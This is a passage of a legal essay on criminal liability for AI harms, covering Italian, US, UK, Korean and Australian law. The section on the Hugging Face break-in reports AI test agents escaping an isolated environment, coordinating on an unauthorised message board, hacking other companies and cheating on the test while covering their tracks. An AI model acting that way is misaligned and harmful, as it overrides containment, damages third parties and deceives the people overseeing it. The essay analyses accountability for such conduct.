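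Italy's Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 took effect on 30 September. It adds Article 437-bis to the Criminal Code, just after an old offence of deliberately failing to install equipment that prevents workplace accidents. Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) sets out four forms of the new crime, all limited to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk.

- Someone intentionally omits the technical safety measures prescribed for designing, training, producing or marketing the system, or omits human oversight. The sentence is one to five years if this endangers life or safety, and two to eight if it endangers the security of the state.
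- Someone does the same through gross negligence, for which the sentence is lower.
- Someone unlawfully alters the system, which carries two to six years, or three to ten where state security is at risk.
- A professional user intentionally fails to provide human oversight.

Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* (2026) gives the reduction for gross negligence as between a sixth and a third. The company can also be fined roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million and lose licences or public contracts.

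Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls traffic lights. Its makers commit the crime if they leave out a required safeguard and the lights put drivers in danger, even if no cars collide. Prosecutors must show both the omission and the danger that followed. Human oversight here means that a person can monitor the system, notice when it goes wrong, and step in or switch it off.

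Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* points out that the offence extends beyond makers and suppliers to professional users, such as a hospital that runs a diagnostic system without supervision. Inside a company, the natural defendant is whoever had the power to require the missing measure, often the person who signs off. Foreign safety officers may also be liable, because Italian courts treat a crime as committed in Italy if part of the conduct, or its result, occurs there. A regulator's case officer neither makes nor uses the system, so the offence doesn't seem to apply to them.

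The safety lead in the example may well escape liability too. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, in a separate chapter. Even a powerful model is not high-risk unless it is part of a high-risk system, such as software that screens patients or runs a power grid. Italy's offence therefore covers the traffic lights but probably not the chatbot that helps someone make a poison.

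A defendant could also question which measures the law prescribed. Law 132 creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act, and some of the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Until they do, prosecutors may struggle to identify a prescribed safeguard that the defendant omitted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental models in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. AI agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at least one other company. The agents were trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026).

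OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. The same day, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their researchers, who had spent six days on OpenAI's premises, found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Slabe's summary. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

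None of the endangerment offences described so far fits these events, because nobody seems to have been in physical danger. The Model Penal Code requires a danger of death or serious injury, and the British Act covers health and safety. Italy's offence extends to state security, but a platform for sharing AI models has little to do with that. The catastrophe section does cover damage without injury, but the two weeks of cleanup by Hugging Face's security team were expensive, not catastrophic. These offences might have applied if the agents had broken into a hospital.

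Computer crime laws fit the conduct much better, but they are much harder to apply to regulators and safety officers. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. One part requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Prosecutors would therefore need a human who intended the break-in. An opinion piece in Common Dreams describes this as a potential loophole and calls for a federal court to test it now.

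A person who deliberately uses an AI agent to hack someone is guilty, just like a thief who sends a child through a window. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI did that. Slabe explains that a company cannot have the required intent on its own, because American and English law both look for an employee or manager with a guilty mind. Slabe therefore proposes a new corporate offence of failing to prevent AI harm.

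Britain has something close to an endangerment offence for computers. Since 2015 the Computer Misuse Act has punished anyone who does an unauthorised act on a computer and intentionally or recklessly creates a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Causing someone or something else to do the act also counts. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, and a safety officer who expected AI agents to stay in their test environment would not have known that.

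This defence gets weaker each time agents escape. A safety officer who approved the July tests could truthfully say that the break-in surprised them, but one who approved the same tests in the same environment a month later, after reading the reports, could not. The second officer still would not have intended a break-in, but a prosecutor would have a good case for recklessness and would then need an offence that requires only recklessness.

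### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

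Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) reports further figures from the complaint. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved some 17,600 actions. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but it had publicly reported only 27 incidents.

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety and by letting its agents into other people's systems. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a large number of people. The state wants a judge to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'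 Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant. That is a small sum for a company of this size, so the court orders matter far more.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the incident OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. No court has ruled on the claims.

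California sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants it may name later, who could in principle include individuals. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping before the attack. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them may not matter much in a civil suit against a company, but the same distinction would matter a great deal in a criminal trial of a person, because ignoring a sign is evidence of recklessness, while missing one is negligence at most.

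The nuisance claim comes closest to an endangerment charge. Maintaining a public nuisance is also a misdemeanour in California, so prosecutors could in theory bring a similar case against an individual, though Bonta has not done so. A criminal case would raise the same question as the civil one, whether nuisance law covers unsafe testing on a company's own machines.

### Arizona's criminal investigation

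Two days later Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". Mayes said her office was looking into a possible ongoing violation of state law, but did not name the other companies or the banks. *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, notes that an investigation does not necessarily lead to charges. According to Infobae, nothing made public by then showed what the agents had done inside the banks or whether any customers had lost money.

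Mayes has not said which offences are under investigation. Arizona's endangerment offence requires a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, so an attack on bank accounts would not meet it. The state's computer tampering law is more promising for prosecutors, because the crime can be committed by recklessly disrupting a computer system without authority. Prosecutors could realistically allege recklessness against someone who kept running agents that were known to escape. They would also have to show that this person, and not just the agent, acted without authority and caused the disruption. Reading a bank's files without disturbing them might not count as disruption.

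### Who draws the line

Critics worry that endangerment offences give prosecutors too much discretion. Every AI release creates some risk, as does every new drug or bridge. When an offence requires a death, prosecutors never hear of most careless decisions. Without that requirement, they must choose a few defendants from thousands of imperfect approvals, guided by words like "substantial" and "reasonable". Voters elect most state attorneys general in the United States, and charging an executive at a famous AI company could be very popular. A safety officer trying to obey the law could not know in advance which risks were acceptable.

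Italian lawmakers faced an earlier version of this problem. According to a paper from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, the bill behind Law 132 required the government to create new crimes without specifying the type of penalty or its maximum. Italy's Constitutional Court expects more precision when parliament delegates the writing of criminal law to the government.

Defenders of these offences can answer that jurors in a gross negligence homicide case get hardly any more guidance, and that knowing someone died makes the defendant's decision look worse to them. Requiring a death therefore limits the number of prosecutions without making it any clearer which conduct is criminal.

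Legislatures can define which risks are criminal and limit who may prosecute. Drivers can look up the legal alcohol limit. The Clean Air Act offence applies only if the pollutant is listed and the defendant actually knew of the danger. In England, a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions unless an inspector or one of certain public bodies brings it, so an ambitious local prosecutor can't act alone.

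AI regulation has no equivalent of the list of pollutants in environmental law. Making it a crime for a company to exceed its own thresholds would reward whichever company set the loosest ones. Until regulators set thresholds, the critics have a strong case against charging someone with endangerment merely for releasing a powerful model. Their case is much weaker when the defendant skipped a specific test or safeguard that the law required, because the defendant could have known exactly what to do.

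## Liability that comes with the post

Honey Rose, the optometrist who looked at the wrong photographs, won her appeal in England because of what she did not know. Ignorance would not have protected a food executive in the United States, where the responsible corporate officer doctrine allows prosecutors to convict a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation and did not, without proving that the manager knew about it. Two Supreme Court cases established the doctrine. People who want the head of an AI company to be personally liable for its releases usually have something like it in mind.

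### A drug wholesaler in Buffalo

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, relabelled them and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged the company and Dotterweich with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs, a misdemeanour under federal law even if nobody meant any harm. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on all three counts.

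An appeals court threw out Dotterweich's conviction because it thought only the company could commit the offence. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden shipment commits the offence. He accepted that this could be hard on people who had no idea anything was wrong. But he said Congress had preferred to put the hardship on those who could at least find out rather than on consumers, who could do nothing to protect themselves.

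Frankfurter refused to say which employees have a responsible share, leaving that to prosecutors, trial judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that guilt is personal, and that nobody had shown Dotterweich even knew about the shipments. Dotterweich's sentence was a $500 fine on each count and 60 days' probation.

### Rats in a Baltimore warehouse

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found rat and mouse droppings and a bale of Jello with a hole gnawed in it. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When the inspectors returned in March, the building was cleaner but still had rodents.

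Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the second letter, he had spoken to the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem. Park didn't think he could have done anything more constructive. But he conceded that the system "wasn't working perfectly" and that, apart from the division head, the same people had been in charge of sanitation in both cities. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

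In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction and stated the test more clearly. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that the defendant failed to do so; a job title alone is not enough. A manager with that authority has to look for violations, fix them, and set up measures to prevent them.

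A defendant can argue that they were "powerless" to prevent the violation. If they produce some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power to prevent it. The defence is narrow. The justices remarked that a company president might be unable to control daily conditions in 874 stores and still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

The Philadelphia letter hurt Park because it showed that he had been warned not to rely on his subordinates. The same reasoning would apply to a chief executive whose AI agents keep escaping from tests. After the first escape, the executive might reasonably accept the safety team's assurance that the problem is under control. Accepting it would be much harder to justify after 80 escapes, and OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents 80 times.

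Justice Potter Stewart, joined by two colleagues, agreed that a manager could be guilty without knowing of the violation, but thought that jurors had to find at least negligence. The trial judge had told them to decide whether Park had "a position of authority and responsibility in the situation". Stewart considered this instruction circular, equivalent to telling jurors "You must find the defendant guilty if you conclude that he is guilty."

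### Prison for the egg producers

The doctrine was easy to accept when the penalties were small fines. An Iowa case then tested it with prison sentences. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, a company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. The federal disease control agency estimated that contaminated eggs gave about 56,000 people in the United States salmonella poisoning in 2010, and officials traced the outbreak to the company.

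Tests of the hens and barns had been coming back positive for salmonella since 2006, and increasingly often. Before July 2010 the company had tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a Minnesota restaurant, and found nothing. The DeCosters had got rid of salmonella at their Maine farms by following consultants' advice. They hired the same consultants for Iowa but did not carry out the advice effectively there. In August 2010 inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters in one building.

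Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. The government accepted that nobody at Quality Egg had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

The DeCosters appealed, arguing that due process forbids imprisoning someone who had no guilty knowledge and did nothing wrong personally. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), two of three Eighth Circuit judges rejected this argument. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that an officer is liable for their own failure to prevent or fix the problem, not for what employees did. She added that Congress may create an offence without a mental element if the penalty is relatively small and conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation. She thought a three-month sentence for a misdemeanour met this test, and noted that another appeals court had upheld the same sentence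 in 1943 for a company president who shipped bad eggs.

Judge Raymond Gruender read *Park* as requiring negligence, and he voted with her only because the trial judge had found that the DeCosters knew or should have known of the risks. Judge Arlen Beam dissented, pointing out that the federal egg safety rule took effect only in July 2010, a few weeks before the outbreak came to light, and that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison.

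The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, disappointing the food and drug industries, according to the law firm Liskow's commentary, *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*. The doctrine therefore stands, but because Murphy also concluded that the DeCosters had been negligent, the decision does not settle whether a careful executive can go to prison for a subordinate's mistake.

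For someone who has spent a career in the drug industry, a 12-year ban from health programmes such as Medicare is a heavier punishment than three months in prison. Federal officials imposed such a ban on three executives of Purdue Pharma after they pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding the painkiller OxyContin. An appeals court later found that the officials had not properly justified the length of the ban.

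### How often prosecutors use the doctrine

Prosecutors rarely use the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022) searched for cases in the drug and medical device industries since 2000 and found 13 prosecutions, from six companies. Eleven defendants pleaded guilty, and juries convicted the other two. In all but three cases the government alleged that the defendant had been personally involved, although the doctrine doesn't require it.

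A first offence carries up to a year in prison. A repeat offence, or one committed with intent to defraud, is a felony carrying up to three years. The Purdue executives avoided prison (Ropes & Gray, *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena*, 2007). In 2011 three former executives of Synthes got between five and nine months over an illegal test of a bone cement, after three patients had died in surgery (Insurance Journal, *Healthcare Execs Facing 'Responsible Corporate Officer' Strict Liability*, 2011). Shaun Thaxter, former head of the drug company Indivior, got six months in 2020 over its marketing of an opioid treatment (Ropes & Gray, *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea*, 2020).

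Daval and colleagues want more prosecutions, because patients otherwise bear the risk while executives collect the revenue. In *No Walk in the Park*, defence lawyers Wasserstein and Ellison (2022) reply that it makes sense to punish a company that lacks the staff to keep its products safe, but not individuals who took no part in the violation and were unaware of it. They also point out that every food and drug felony charge includes the misdemeanour, so a jury that rejects the felony can still convict on the lesser charge.

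Federal policy has moved towards the defence lawyers' view. The White House's executive order *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (2025) calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to focus on people who knew that their conduct was unlawful. The order covers offences created by regulations, whereas the food and drug misdemeanour is in a statute. But it will probably still make prosecutors more cautious, because many violations of that statute consist of breaking FDA rules.

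### Britain's offence for bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime, under which a bank has to name the individual responsible for each important part of its business. Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* added a crime, with up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove that:

- the defendant was a senior manager of the bank;
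- they took or agreed to a decision about how to run the business, or failed to take steps they could have taken to prevent it;
- they were aware of a risk that the decision might cause the bank to fail;
- their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position;
- the decision did cause the failure.

So here, unlike in *Park*, the post only limits who can be charged. Prosecutors still have to prove awareness and causation, the two elements they find hardest to establish in homicide cases.

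No prosecutor appears to have used section 36 since it took effect in March 2016. A lawyer quoted in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* predicted that a successful prosecution was very unlikely. According to Black and Kershaw's *Criminalising Bank Managers*, the parliamentary commission on banking standards also recognised this, but hoped that the offence would make managers "pause for thought".

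British banks also seldom fail. In March 2023 the Bank of England sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1. That probably counts as a failure under the Act, but the trouble started with the bank's American parent, not with a decision in London.

In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, used the regime's civil powers to fine Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that a supplier was ready for TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018, after which many customers lost access to their accounts. An AI safety officer who accepts a supplier's assurance that a model is safe would be in much the same position, although no AI company outside finance has to answer to such a regulator.

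The British government plans to lighten the regime by requiring advance approval for fewer senior posts, according to CMS's *HMT* (2026), a law firm's summary. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, however, a company can be guilty of a crime that one of its senior managers commits. Lewis Silkin's *Corporate criminal liability* (2026) notes that the Act defines a senior manager more broadly than the banking rules do. If a safety lead is convicted, the employer could therefore be convicted too.

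### South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act

South Korea went further than Britain after a series of industrial deaths. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, requires the head of an organisation to set up a working safety system, with staff and a budget, and to make sure the organisation fixes known problems. If a breach of those duties leads to a death, the penalty is at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000). A judge can avoid the minimum by imposing a fine or suspending the sentence.

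Most cases concern workers, but the Act also covers members of the public who die because of a defect in a product, a public facility or public transport. It applies to the heads of ministries, local governments and public corporations as well as chief executives.

By July 2025 the authorities had opened about 1,250 investigations into workplace accidents, according to the National Assembly Research Service, and nearly three quarters of them were unfinished. Prosecutors had brought charges in about 120 cases, and courts had ruled in more than 50. About one case in ten ended in acquittal, and judges suspended about 86% of the prison sentences.

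The exceptions are severe. In 2023 the head of Hankuk Steel was sentenced to a year in prison after a slab crushed a worker, becoming the first chief executive jailed under the Act. In September 2025 a trial court gave the head of the battery maker Arisell 15 years over a factory fire that killed 23 people.

Prosecutors have been slower to use the part of the law about the public. In July 2023 a river burst through a temporary embankment at Osong and flooded an underpass, killing 14 people. In January 2025 prosecutors charged the mayor of Cheongju, whose city managed the river, and the former head of the national agency whose bridge works had weakened the riverbank. Both were charged as heads of bodies that ran something dangerous, not as regulators. An early version of the bill would have punished officials who neglected their duty to supervise a business, but lawmakers dropped that provision.

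### Due diligence in Australia

Most Australian states share a model work safety law that requires every officer of a business to exercise due diligence so that the business meets its safety duties. Officers must keep their knowledge of safety up to date, understand the hazards of the operation, see that it has the resources and processes to control them, make sure that reports of incidents get a timely response, and check that all of this is done. An officer can breach this duty before any accident happens. If someone is hurt, prosecutors don't need to prove that the officer knew of the danger.

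An officer is someone who makes, or takes part in making, decisions that affect all or a substantial part of the business. That excludes many people with safety duties. When a truck driver was electrocuted at a road contractor's site near Canberra, prosecutors charged the project manager as an officer. The court acquitted him in 2015 because he managed projects but did not help to run the company.

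New Zealand copied the Australian duty, and in 2024 convicted Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, of breaching it after a falling container killed a stevedore on a night shift. The port had written safety rules, but the judge found that Gibson had not done enough to check whether they worked on the docks, and fined him NZ$130,000.

Recklessness and deaths carry heavier penalties. Slabe, who as a policy adviser helped introduce Australian workplace manslaughter offences, notes that officers can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work.

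### The price of a veto

These laws would treat the people involved in an AI release quite differently. The table assumes that each law covers AI models, though most currently don't.

| Law | Adviser without a veto | Safety officer with a veto | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine | Probably not, if really powerless | Yes | Yes |
| UK section 36 | Only if the post counts as senior management, and they knew of the risk and did not try to stop the decision | Yes, if the post counts and they knew of the risk | Yes, if they knew of the risk |
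| South Korean Act | No | Only if they have the final say on safety across the company | Usually |
| Australian due diligence | Only if they help to run the business | Probably | Yes |

A veto makes the biggest difference under *Park*, because the prosecution has to prove little more than the power to stop a release. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could argue that they were powerless because they can only make recommendations, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves Risk Reports together with the chief executive, could not. Several people can also be guilty of the same violation under the doctrine, so both of Anthropic's approvers could be, and so might the members of a council like Google DeepMind's if they had real authority.

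A company that wants to protect its safety staff therefore has a reason to take away their veto, which is bad for everyone else. The officer may also want to give it up. Someone who faces prison for a release that goes wrong, but no penalty for an unnecessary delay, will either refuse the job or block too many releases.

One remedy is to keep the chief executive liable whatever the safety officer decides, so that giving the officer a veto does not shift the risk down to them. South Korea's labour ministry takes roughly this position, holding that appointing a chief safety officer does not excuse the chief executive unless the officer really has the final say. A legislature could also protect an officer who advised against a release in writing and was overruled.

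Another remedy is to make the veto compulsory. A drug manufacturer in the EU must employ a "qualified person" who certifies each batch before it can be sold. People accept this job and its legal risk, but they have a professional qualification and detailed standards for what to check. An AI safety officer has neither, so the same risk would be harder to accept.

An officer without a veto can still be prosecuted for what they say or hide. Amy Winslow, the former chief executive of Magellan Diagnostics, pleaded guilty to selling misbranded devices after the company hid a fault in its lead tests. The company's director of quality and regulatory affairs pleaded guilty to making false statements (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*). In the law firm Cooley's view, prosecutors are turning from chief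 executives towards the staff directly responsible for a violation (*DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events*, 2026). Such cases depend on what the person knew and hid, so it makes no difference whether they had a veto.

### What could apply to AI today

American prosecutors could already use the doctrine against the makers of AI medical devices, because software that diagnoses or treats patients falls under the same statute as Park's warehouse. If a company sold such software without the clearance it needed, an executive with the power to stop the sales could be guilty even without knowing that the clearance was missing. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside that statute.

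Section 36 could apply to senior managers who let an AI system trade until their bank collapsed, since the offence covers any decision about how to run the business. South Korea's Act could cover an AI system that drives a train or controls factory machinery, but probably not a chatbot, because the Act defines a product as a movable object. South Korea's separate AI law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on administrative fines. The Australian duty protects other people as well as workers from risks that arise from a company's work, so prosecutors could try to apply it to an AI product. However, a court might well decide that a user's conversation with a chatbot is too remote from the company's work.

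Any liability of this kind aimed at general-purpose models would need new legislation, but the responsible corporate officer doctrine would be fairly easy to add. The statute would need a company violation that carries a criminal penalty, and could then include "any responsible corporate officer" among the people who can be guilty, as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act do. California's SB 53 has suitable violations, but its penalties are only civil.

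Liability that comes with the post would be fairest for specific failures. Slabe accepts liability without proof of a mental state for a company that misses a reporting deadline or releases a model without a required audit, but wants fault to matter when the penalties and stigma are severe. An executive can check whether an audit took place, but nobody can guarantee that a model is safe. A law that convicted every responsible officer whose model turned out to be dangerous would therefore come close to demanding the impossible, which *Park* ruled out.

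Tsetis, the investor who complained that nobody is personally accountable for AI, used to run the hair supplement company Nutrafol, and the doctrine applies in that industry. Yet Tsetis asks for consequences only for leaders who knowingly release a system that poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems, which is less than *Park* allows.

In the invented example, the company's own rule called for a delay after a result like the one in the novice trial. If a statute with a criminal penalty and a responsible officer clause had required that delay, the safety lead would have had almost no defence. The small sample, the killer's free choice and the five novices who succeeded unaided would not matter, because the crime would be complete on the day of release. The chief executive would probably be guilty too. The regulator's case officer would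 not be guilty, because the doctrine covers people who run a business and the case officer only supervised one.

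## Officials who neglect their duty: misconduct in public office and its replacement

England has an offence, misconduct in public office, that applies only to people who hold public office, such as the regulator's case officer. It is a common-law crime, meaning that judges developed it over centuries and no statute defines it. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Parliament is now close to replacing the offence.

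### A death in a Hull police station

In April 1998 Christopher Alder, a former paratrooper, died on the floor of a police station in Hull. Cameras recorded him lying unconscious and struggling to breathe while officers stood around him talking. They said they had thought he was faking. Prosecutors charged five officers with manslaughter and misconduct in public office, but in 2002 the trial judge told the jury to acquit them.

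The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, then asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law, which English procedure allows without reopening an acquittal. The court's ruling, *Attorney General's Reference (No 3 of 2003)*, still provides the standard definition of the offence. A public officer commits it if, while acting as one, they wilfully neglect their duty or wilfully misconduct themselves so badly that it amounts to an abuse of the public's trust, without reasonable excuse or justification.

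Most of the argument in a neglect case is about the word "wilfully". The officer must know that they have a duty to act, or realise that they may have one and not care. An officer who honestly thinks the man on the floor is pretending may be incompetent, but has probably not wilfully neglected him. The judges also said that a mistake, even a serious one, is not enough. An official who honestly took a worrying AI trial result for a fluke would have a similar defence.

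Officials have been convicted for neglect alone. In *R v Dytham* (1979), a uniformed constable watched from about 30 yards away as a man was kicked to death outside a club, did nothing, and drove off, saying he was going off duty. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction.

### Why it rarely reaches people who make decisions

Most defendants have been police officers and prison staff, accused of things like selling information or having sex with prisoners. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the offence as "relatively infrequently used", though prosecutions began to rise in the mid-2000s.

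Officials who made bad safety decisions hardly appear among the defendants, probably in large part because of how the offence is defined. Dytham had one obvious thing to do, whereas a civil servant deciding whether to delay a medicine has to weigh harm on both sides, usually takes advice from colleagues, and nearly always has a memo recording the reasoning. This makes wilful neglect hard to prove. "Abuse of the public's trust" also describes a prison officer who takes bribes much better than a conscientious official who made a wrong decision. The few attempts to prosecute senior figures have mostly failed.

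### What the Law Commission recommended

The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, reviewed the offence and reported in December 2020. It found almost every part of the definition unclear. There was doubt about who held a public office, and in 2014 the Court of Appeal had to settle that a paramedic did not. Investigators and juries struggled with "abuse of the public's trust". The state of mind that prosecutors had to prove varied with the circumstances, and it was unclear whether "reasonable excuse" was a defence or part of the crime. The Commission was also concerned about how often prosecutors used the offence in contentious cases.

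The Law Commission made 22 recommendations in 2020, including replacing misconduct in public office with two offences, one for corruption and one for breach of duty. It also recommended a statutory list of the posts that count as public offices, maximum sentences of between 10 and 14 years, and requiring the prosecution service's consent to start a case. An earlier royal commission had advised against writing the offence into statute because doing so would be difficult.

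### Clause 14

The UK government adopted much of this in the *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, known as the Hillsborough Law. It is named after the Sheffield stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool football fans. The police covered up their mistakes and blamed the fans. Much of the bill concerns honesty after something has gone wrong, including clause 12 on misleading the public. Part 3 abolishes misconduct in public office and creates two new offences.

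Under clause 14, prosecutors would have to prove that:

- the defendant held one of the public offices listed in Schedule 4;
- the office put them under a duty to prevent death or serious injury, or the risk of it;
- they knew, or ought to have known, that they had this duty;
- in breach of it, they intentionally or recklessly caused death or serious injury, or created a significant risk of it;
- their conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of them in the circumstances.

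The maximum sentence is 14 years, seven times the maximum under section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work Act. This is an endangerment offence, since creating the risk is enough to commit it. The judge, not the jury, decides whether the duty existed. A defendant can plead a reasonable excuse, and once they produce some evidence of one, prosecutors have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The words "ought to have known" apply only to the duty; for the danger, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness. So an official could be guilty without realising that stopping the danger was their job, but not if they never noticed the danger.

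The ministry's notes wrongly state that liability "requires an awareness, on the part of the office holder, of their obligations". The clause has no such requirement, and a court would follow the clause, because the notes are not part of the bill and Parliament has not endorsed them. The clause makes conviction easier than under the Court of Appeal's definition, which required an officer to know of the duty or at least suspect that it existed.

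### The case officer, element by element

If the invented regulator is British and the case officer is a civil servant, the officer holds public office, because Schedule 4 covers nearly everyone in the civil service. Working for an independent regulator would make little difference, because the schedule also covers people with public functions at bodies that Parliament or ministers set up, if ministers appoint most of the members.

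The duty is much harder to prove. Clause 14 punishes only breaches of duties that already exist. The ministry intends it for soldiers, firefighters, police officers and others whom people rely on for protection, and nobody relied on the case officer in that way. Prosecutors could reply that the clause doesn't mention reliance, and that there is little point in sending test results to a regulator unless somebody there has to react to them. A written instruction to pass on alarming results would help the prosecution. Still, a judge would probably find no duty, for the same reasons as under the ordinary law of omissions, and that would end the case.

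If the judge did find a duty, the officer would struggle to deny that they ought to have known about it, at least if it was in their job description. The case would then depend heavily on whether they had read the results. An officer who filed them unread was not aware of what they showed and would probably escape liability, unless a covering email had warned them. An officer who read them knew that the model might help someone to kill. Claiming to have taken the result for a fluke would help them no more than it helps the safety lead, and prosecutors could ask whether it was reasonable to do nothing.

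The defence would also argue that filing a document doesn't create a risk, since the company built and released the model. That argument looks weak because the bill defines an "act" to include an omission, and an offence of failing to prevent harm would cover very little if it excluded people who let a danger continue.

How much risk the officer was responsible for is a better question. If the trial result was real, the chance that the model would make the difference in at least one attack was about 0.32 a year, on the guesses used earlier. The officer could only have reduced that risk if the company would have obeyed a request for delay (60%) and the attackers could not have used another model instead (50%). If the delay would have lasted until the company fixed the model, the officer's silence added a risk of

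0.32 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10

or about one in ten a year. An officer who saw only a one-in-three chance that the result was real would have put it at about one in thirty.

The bill does not define "significant". In *R v Lang* (2005), a case about sentencing dangerous offenders, the Court of Appeal took the word to mean "noteworthy, of considerable amount or importance". A one-in-thirty annual chance of a killing could well meet that test. Such odds would defeat a homicide charge, but clause 14 would only require prosecutors to prove that the risk was significant.

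Whether the officer's conduct fell far below what was expected also depends on what they did with the file. An officer who never looked at the results has a weak argument on this element, because sending them to a superior would have taken one email, although not looking helps them on recklessness. An officer who read the results carefully and judged the evidence too thin has a strong argument. As a reasonable excuse, the officer might show that a manager had told them to leave the file alone, or that the agency had given them several hundred others that month.

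Even if a statute required the agency to block models after a result like this one, the officer would argue that the duty belonged to the people in charge, because statutes usually put such duties on an agency or a minister.

### Testers who cannot block a model

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute work for a government department, so they hold public office too. They may still have a duty under clause 14 even though they can't stop a release. An emergency call handler can't put out a fire, but one who heard about a fire and told nobody would very likely have breached a duty to prevent death.

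Like the call handler, the institute's testers may be the first to hear of a danger. But callers depend on the handler, whose job is to get help to them, while the institute's job is to inform the companies and the government. No statute seems to require its staff to protect anyone. A court would probably find that they have no such duty.

An internal rule could change that. If the institute required testers to alert a minister on the day they found a lethal capability, prosecutors could argue that the testers' posts now carried a duty to prevent a risk of death. The rule would be a good one, but a manager nervous about clause 14 might wrongly decide not to write it down.

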